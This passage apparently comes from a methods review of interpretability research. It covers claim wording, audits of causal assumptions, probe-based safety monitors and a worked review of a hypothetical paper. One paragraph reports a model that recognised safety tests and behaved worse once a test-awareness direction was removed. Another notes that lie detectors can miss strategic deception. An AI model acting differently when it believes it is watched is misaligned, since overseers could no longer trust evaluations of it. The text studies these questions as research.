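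A written plan should fix the rule for choosing sites, the range of edit strengths, the main measure, the number of control draws, the grounds for excluding a network and the result that would count as failure. If the claim concerns retrained networks, researchers have to split the networks as well as the prompts into development and test sets. A researcher with eight training runs could develop the procedure on three and test it on the other five. If she adjusted it until it worked on all eight, she would have no unseen networks left to test it on.

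## Judging whether a paper's claim matches its evidence

A paper can overclaim through a single verb, even if its experiments are sound. If a researcher trains a probe for grammatical number and writes that BERT "encodes" number, many readers will think BERT relies on that information.

### Verbs and the tests they call for

Joshi and colleagues ranked the terms used in such claims by the level of evidence they require. In the codebook for their survey of 50 papers, "predicts" and "is decodable from" require only observation, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" require an intervention, and "encodes", "represents", "computes", "controls" and "the circuit" require counterfactual evidence. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 used wording stronger than the method supported. In 23 of these, the wording was two levels too strong, typically because the researchers had run a probe and written that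 the model "encodes" something. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overstated claims, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

These figures depend heavily on judgement. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation with human oversight and found a gap in 53.5% of claims. When the same model repeated the task from a fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9%. Seven language models all agreed on the strength of the wording for only about a third of the claims. Joshi and colleagues also place "encodes" at both ends of their scale. Their checklist for authors requires only an association for the word, while their codebook puts it at the opposite end, so an author who uses it can't expect readers to know which sense is meant.

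It is safer to tie each wording to a test. The table gives the least a reviewer should ask for.

| Wording | What readers will understand | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| "X is decodable from this layer" | A probe can predict X from the activations. | Accuracy on new words and templates, compared with a control task |
| "The model encodes X" | Training made X available here, and perhaps the model relies on it. | The tests above, a comparison with random networks, and a definition that separates "encodes" from "uses" |
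| "The model represents X" | This state stands for X itself and can be wrong about X. | Inputs that separate X from its correlates, evidence of use, and a check that errors in the state predict errors in the output |
| "The model uses X" | The unedited computation depends on X. | Swaps that produce the counterfactual target more often than matched controls do, and checks for an abnormal route |
| "This direction controls the behaviour" | Edits along it change the behaviour predictably. | Edits both ways along the direction, matched controls, and a measure of side effects |
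| "This is the mechanism" | Nothing else produces the behaviour. | All the tests for "uses", plus rival explanations that predict something different and fail |
| "Transformers do this" | Networks of this kind tend to work this way. | The whole procedure repeated in retrained networks and other transformer models |

Saying that a direction "controls" a behaviour can mean that a researcher can change the behaviour by editing the direction, or that the network itself sets the behaviour through that direction. A steering experiment supports only the first meaning. Sutter and colleagues were able to make a subject's gender control the number of the verb, but this doesn't show that the unedited model conjugates verbs by gender.

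*Case Study: Probing Classifiers*, a web page that grades probing as a method, uses a coarser scale. A probe result alone leaves a claim at "Proposed". The page compares a probe to a binding assay, which shows that a drug attaches to its target but not that it affects a patient. An intervention along the probe's direction can raise the claim to "Causally suggestive", and adding control tasks and agreement from an independent method can raise it to "Mechanistically supported". This top grade is too generous for a claim of causal use, because it doesn't explicitly require retrained networks or matched controls for the intervention.

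### An audit of stated assumptions

A paper can use the right verb for its claim without explaining why the intervention supports that verb. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether authors state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. In activation patching, one such condition is that the edit doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu focus especially on "validation metric substitution", in which authors present a good score, such as a high IIA, as causal support without stating the assumptions it needs to count as such.

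They chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and one coder judged each paper on four questions.

| Question | Results for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 0 explicit with a basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
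| Is there a test that could show the claim to be false? | 0 yes, 3 a sensitivity analysis only, 7 no |
| Does a validation metric stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that distinguished metrics from assumptions were Makelov and colleagues' work on illusory subspaces and a study of how reliable causal probing is. Both mainly critiqued methods, so Lin and Liu suspect that researchers make this distinction only when it is their subject.

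The May 2026 version of the audit reports two samples, one of ten papers and one of 30, so accounts differ on how many it covered. Two people coded the larger sample from the papers' titles, abstracts and publication details. They found metric substitution in 19 papers when the more lenient coder's judgment settled disagreements, and in 26 when the harsher coder's did. Under the lenient rule, it occurred in all six papers on sparse autoencoders but in only two of the seven on activation patching, where researchers have written a good deal about illusions.

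Lin and Liu's most prominent result is that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on identification assumptions. The larger sample can't establish this, because they judged it from abstracts, which don't show what sections a paper has. They searched the main text of only the ten papers in the first sample, which they selected deliberately, so those ten can't show how common the problem is. A missing section is also weak evidence that a paper ignores its assumptions, since six of the ten discussed theirs in part.

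The coders often disagreed about partial disclosure too. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, and would have done so for about 42% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.57 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu think the coders disagreed because authors state their assumptions unclearly, but vague coding rules or abstracts with too little information could equally explain it.

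Lin and Liu want authors who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, authors would offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it, and they would explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. This would help reviewers, but authors can disclose only the assumptions they have thought of. For example, Lin and Liu criticize a 2023 paper on indirect object identification for not addressing a concern about parallel pathways, but by the dates they give, Makelov and colleagues raised that concern a year after the paper.

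### How strict the standard should be

Researchers disagree about how much of this a paper should have to do. Joshi and colleagues want authors to name the exact quantity they are measuring, the edits they allow, and the rival explanations that their evidence can't distinguish. They give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised. A magnet can tell them apart, but looking at them or weighing them can't. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no analysis of that dataset can show which one a feature tracks. A reader who knows this can predict that the feature may fail on text where sentiment and topic vary separately.

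Their standard is stricter for some purposes than for others. A yes/no classifier needs only a representation in which a plane separates the two classes. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the right individual coordinates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts more weight on statistics. It treats an explanation as an estimate that needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with a null model. IIA, for example, is calculated from a limited sample of pairs and often depends on a partly random search, yet papers usually report it as a single number. If incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, and does not require authors to use its notation.

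Advocates of the pragmatic view have a different worry, that researchers can satisfy internal standards for years without achieving anything useful. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues set out this view and recommend judging research by a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal.

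Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They measured how accurately and sparsely these models reconstructed activations, but felt they learned little from the scores. They learned more by testing a prediction that a probe built on a few autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar data. It mostly didn't, and this result, along with others, led them to give autoencoders a lower priority.

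Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, but it was also unusually good at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A Google DeepMind post cites this as a case where partial understanding was enough, but acknowledges that ruling out side effects is a core difficulty. A large edit might also make a model behave badly by disrupting it. If subtracting random directions of the same size also produced 8%, the result would be weak evidence about the role of test awareness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* otherwise shares the pragmatic view, but argues that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce false discoveries if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty.

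Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy matters only if it carries over to other situations, and that showing this requires ruling out explanations that would succeed on the proxy alone. The Google DeepMind team gives a similar warning, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to become unreliable when people optimise for them. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the post, identifies this as a risk throughout the approach.

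Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), objects that researchers can improve a metric without understanding the model any better. On a proxy task, methods that examine a model's internals compete with simple methods that avoid this extra work. Research would then continue because it beat a baseline, whether or not it showed how the model works.

That worry applies less to proxy tasks as Google DeepMind defines them, because its definition allows any prediction that could turn out to be false. For example, if refusal depends on one direction, deleting that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests. An interchange intervention with a counterfactual target also fits the definition. For claims of causal use, the pragmatic view and the stricter ones can therefore lead to the same experiment, and they differ mainly over which claims are worth testing.

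Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers who developed DAS, does not accept that interpretability is in worse shape than other areas of AI, though he thinks its researchers worry the most about their methods. He compares it with post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Some reports attributed supposed breakthroughs in post-training to contaminated data, and others contradicted them, but nobody declared a crisis. He would like all areas of AI to be more introspective.

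In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. He thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists.

Potts's comparison is a fair objection to holding interpretability papers to a higher standard than other AI papers, but it can't settle whether a particular claim is true. Easy access to networks is also a reason to expect more controls, since an interpretability researcher can often run a null model in minutes, while a biologist can't randomise an animal's brain and repeat the experiment. It is reasonable to require a paper that claims a network uses a variable to state that claim precisely and include a null model, because the two requirements catch different errors. A paper that claims only usefulness doesn't need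 to explain the mechanism, but it still needs a null model.

### When recovery is enough

Some applications need only a reliable probe. For example, a monitor might read a deployed model's activations and raise an alert when they suggest that a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Its developers claim that it will detect such requests in new data. That claim can be true even if the model never uses the information, so a failed swap test doesn't count against it.

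Failure on new kinds of input is a serious objection. In 2026, Kramár and colleagues studied probes for monitoring a production system. According to Joshi and colleagues, the paper presents probes as promising and reports both that they can fail to generalise and that they were deployed successfully. They consider it a good example of careful wording because its claims are about how well the system performs, not what the model represents.

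A balanced test set can make a monitor look much better than it will be in use. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of the test requests are harmful, 99% of its alerts are correct. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests will include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. The probe will catch 950 of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 9,990 of the harmless ones, so only 8.7% of its alerts will be correct. Developers should report both error rates at the threshold they intend to use, on traffic like that of the deployed system.

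A monitor also needs a different baseline. If a probe works equally well on a randomly initialised network, that undermines a claim about what the model learned in training, but the probe still works as a monitor. A more relevant comparison is with a simple classifier that reads the text directly. If the classifier does as well as the probe, there may be no reason to use activations.

Causal use matters again if the developers claim more than detection. If they propose to delete the monitored direction to make the model safe, they need evidence that the behaviour depends on it. Monitoring a variable that the model doesn't use is also risky, because further training could remove or move the variable without affecting the behaviour. Developers should therefore retest the monitor after every update.

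### Reviewing an invented submission

A hypothetical paper's abstract reads, "Transformers encode subject number in a single direction, which is the mechanism of verb agreement." The authors trained a language model and fitted a linear probe to the noun's activation at layer 6. The probe classified 94% of nouns correctly as singular or plural and scored 71% on a control task. The authors then swapped the activation's component along the probe's direction between sentences and checked whether the model chose "is" or "are" as predicted. The swap succeeded 82% of the time on 500 pairs of sentences whose nouns differed in number. Swapping along a direction fitted to scrambled labels succeeded 51% of the time. The authors repeated the procedure in five models retrained from new seeds and found the effect in three.

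The probe's 94% accuracy is a good result. If the control task gave each noun a random label, with both labels equally common, a probe that memorised 42% of the nouns and guessed the rest would score 0.42 + 0.58/2, or 71%. Memorising the same share would also give 71% on the real task, so memorisation at that level can't explain 94%. The probe may still rely on spelling or on something else that correlates with number, so a reviewer should ask how it performs on new nouns, irregular plurals and new templates. The word "encode" also suggests that training produced the information, so the reviewer should ask for a comparison with random networks.

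The swap result is harder to interpret. The tested direction beat the control by 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 37 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent, so chance variation between pairs is unlikely to explain the gap. But the control reproduced 62% of the effect (51/82), which would fail Eftekharizadeh's rule that a control's share must stay below half.

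The control probably scores high because the scrambled edit damages the model and there are only two possible verbs. An edit with no effect would score 0% on label-changing pairs, but one that made the model choose between the verbs at random would score about 50%. Label-preserving pairs, where the right answer is the original one, can test this explanation. If the scrambled edit makes about half of those answers wrong, it is mostly causing damage. The tested edit needs the same check.

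The authors also drew only one scrambled direction, and another might have scored 30% or 70%. A reviewer should ask for at least 19 draws. They should also ask whether the edits were similar in size and whether clamping the later layers removes the effect.

If an effect appears in three of five retrained models, it isn't peculiar to the original network. But five models are too few to estimate precisely how often it occurs. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of training runs with the effect is about 15% to 95%. The authors should report the effect measured in each of the five models, explain how they decided that an effect was present, and investigate the two models where they didn't find one.

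The evidence supports this claim:

"In one trained model, a linear probe recovers subject number from the noun's activation at layer 6. Swapping the component along the probe's direction produces the predicted verb on 82% of label-changing pairs, compared with 51% for one scrambled-label control. We found an effect in three of five retrained models."

The evidence does not support the claim "The model uses this direction to choose its verbs." To support it, the authors need the results on label-preserving pairs, additional scrambled directions, matched edit sizes and a check for abnormal routes. None of this requires training another network, so a reviewer should request it first.

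The evidence also doesn't support "This direction is the mechanism by which transformers make verbs agree." The authors tested only one architecture and no rival explanations, and they didn't find the effect in two of the models they retrained. More work might justify the claim about use, but the sentence about transformers should be removed from the abstract now. If the narrower claim replaced it, the paper would be worth publishing.
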